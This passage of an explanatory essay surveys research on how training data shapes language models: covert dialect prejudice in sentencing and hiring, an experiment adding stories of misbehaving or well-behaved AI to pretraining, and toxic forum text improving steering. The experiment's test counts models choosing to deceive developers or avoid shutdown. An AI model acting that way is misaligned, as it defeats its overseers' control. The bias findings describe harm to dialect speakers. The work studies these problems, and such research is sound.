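Prejudice is harder to test for than myths, which have a correct answer to check against, because it may affect how a model treats people without appearing in anything the model says about them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of prejudice with a method from linguistics. In the original version, people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers, so any difference in their judgements must come from the dialect.

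The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers showed the language models one version at a time and asked what its writer tends to be like. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" for the two versions. These prompts never mentioned race, but in a separate test the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly.

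Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, up to GPT-4. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans previously recorded in people, including those from 1933. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 and 22.8 percent of cases, respectively. Real trials aren't run this way, but the models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and an employer might well use a model to screen applicants'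 writing.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback, to see what post-training had changed. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5 when the prompt named African Americans, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when dialect was the only clue. The second change could easily be due to chance, though the comparison used only nine prompts and could have missed a small improvement. GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in other ways. Still, the contrast between the two results is large. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more of the hidden kind.

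Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers know about open racism, so they filter it from the training data and penalize it in post-training, but common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. A developer could add such examples, but the study did not test whether that would work.

Newer models show the same bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with public weights, including both base and instruction-tuned ones, on how they would judge a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they calculated

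q = log P(adjective | text in the dialect) − log P(adjective | same text in standard American English),

after adjusting for the adjective's length in tokens. For an adjective of one token, a q of 0.69 means that the dialect makes it twice as probable. All ten models associated African American English with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and most treated Nigerian Pidgin even worse.

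The results differed for Standard Nigerian English, which the models favoured over the American standard for tenants but penalized more as the relationship became closer. Abdullah and Orji conclude that prestige matters as well as race. However, a model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may differ from what Nigerians write, even though two native speakers checked them.

The way a system uses a model can make the bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models rated two versions of a text together than when they rated each on its own. A system that ranks job applicants against each other makes this kind of side-by-side comparison.

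Filtering the pretraining data can also backfire. Abdullah and Orji cite earlier work in which programs that detect toxic language flagged African American English more often than standard English with the same meaning. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that, after filtering, the dialect appears in as little as 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets. A filter meant to remove racist text may remove much of what Black Americans wrote while leaving subtler prejudice in place. The same paper cites evidence that the reward models used in post-training often rate texts in the dialect lower, so learning from human preferences could add to the bias.

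### Stories about AI

Language models also learn from descriptions of AI, including films about murderous robots and research papers about models that deceive their developers. A model told to act as an AI assistant might draw on these descriptions to predict how an AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text.

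One model was trained on ordinary web data. For the second, a filter removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents, including nearly all that described AI unfavourably. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent of computer-written documents. These described AI systems that misbehave for one model, and AI systems that consider misbehaving but decide against it for the other. The added documents were news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters, with thousands written for each scenario. They shared an attitude but not wording, much as documents on the web do.

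The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the scenarios in about two-thirds of the questions. All four models then went through the same post-training, with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The post-trained models also had a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices.

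| Pretraining data | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, other scenarios | Post-trained, covered scenarios | Post-trained, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. On the covered scenarios, post-training narrowed the gap between the first and last models from 35.5 points to 24.2, leaving about two-thirds of the benefit.

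A developer can get most of this benefit without training a new model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last billion tokens of training, the base model chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time, and the post-trained model chose it 9.4 percent of the time.

With the good examples, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell slightly, by two to four points, though the model in the last row lost 11 points on easy science questions. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

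The post-training in this experiment was weak. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or resistance to shutdown, and it left out newer methods that leading companies use. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model of about the same size, made misaligned choices on only 7.7 percent of the covered scenarios under the same standing instruction. The good examples therefore improved this recipe, but other recipes may reach a similar score without them.

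The questions are also much simpler than real situations. Picking the right one of two described actions does not prove that a model would take it when working on its own, and models of this size are not capable enough for a realistic test. Tice and colleagues tried stories with kind AI characters as an alternative, but these helped much less than documents about high-stakes decisions, so the documents may have to resemble the test fairly closely.

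### Toxic text as an aid to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where keeping some bad examples in the training data made a model easier to control. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

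One of these, called steering, changes the model's internal state while it writes. Researchers find the direction in that state that best separates toxic from harmless text, then push the state toward the harmless side at each step. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

| Control | No 4chan text | 10 percent 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Request to be respectful, in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
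| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any control, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. With each of the controls, it was less toxic than the clean-text model, although the difference was small for instruction tuning. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10 percent.

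Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so some concepts share directions. For a concept i with direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units, so the developer can push harder without damaging other abilities.

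In a toy model that represented 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They did not measure entanglement directly in the larger models, but they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal state of a model trained with 4chan text. This result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

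Strong steering also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. In the model with 10 percent 4chan text, it raised the prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23, so each correct token received about 46 percent less probability on average. Weak steering barely raised this error, so its drop from 36.3 to 16.3 is the more useful result.

The models were tiny by current standards and trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share of toxic text for their own models. They leave open whether the result holds for other unwanted traits. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity, and such programs can mistake dialect for abuse.

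### Combining data choices with post-training

The two experiments support planning the pretraining data and the post-training together. A developer who judged the 4chan models before post-training would have rejected the one that later proved easiest to control. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model with added stories of misbehaving AI likewise made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before post-training but fewer after it. They suggest the reason may be the one Li and colleagues proposed. But when they added those stories only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained model made misaligned choices about 42 percent of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 33.5 percent for the ordinary model. Adding bad examples is therefore risky until someone can explain when it helps.

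Training on 4chan text is especially risky for a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model without steering gets more toxic output than they would from a model trained on clean data. Training on good examples is safer because it changes the base model itself.

Removing text before training is a more reliable remedy for copying than for bad attitudes. A model may need to have seen abuse or deception to recognize them, but it doesn't have to memorize a chapter to avoid reciting it. There is also no sign that training on more copies of a novel makes it easier to stop a model from reciting it.

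Adding text may change a model's attitudes more easily than it reduces memorization of exact wording. Tice and colleagues left the unfavourable documents in place and outweighed them by adding about 1 percent new documents. In the Hubble tests, diluting the inserted passages took 400 billion tokens of extra data, and a developer can't counter a memorized paragraph by writing documents that teach its opposite.

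The effect on attitudes may also last longer. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, the models made misaligned choices about as often as before. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on other novels made models reproduce memorized books again. The tests are not equivalent, because the novels resembled the memorized text while the programming tasks had nothing to do with AI behaviour. Fine-tuning on stories about treacherous machines would be a fairer comparison.

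With attitudes, the developer also has to decide what the model should learn instead. Few people would defend a prejudice against a dialect, but the same technique could shift a model's views on a political party, and users might never notice. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could use the technique to give a model bad values, and they leave open which values a developer should choose.
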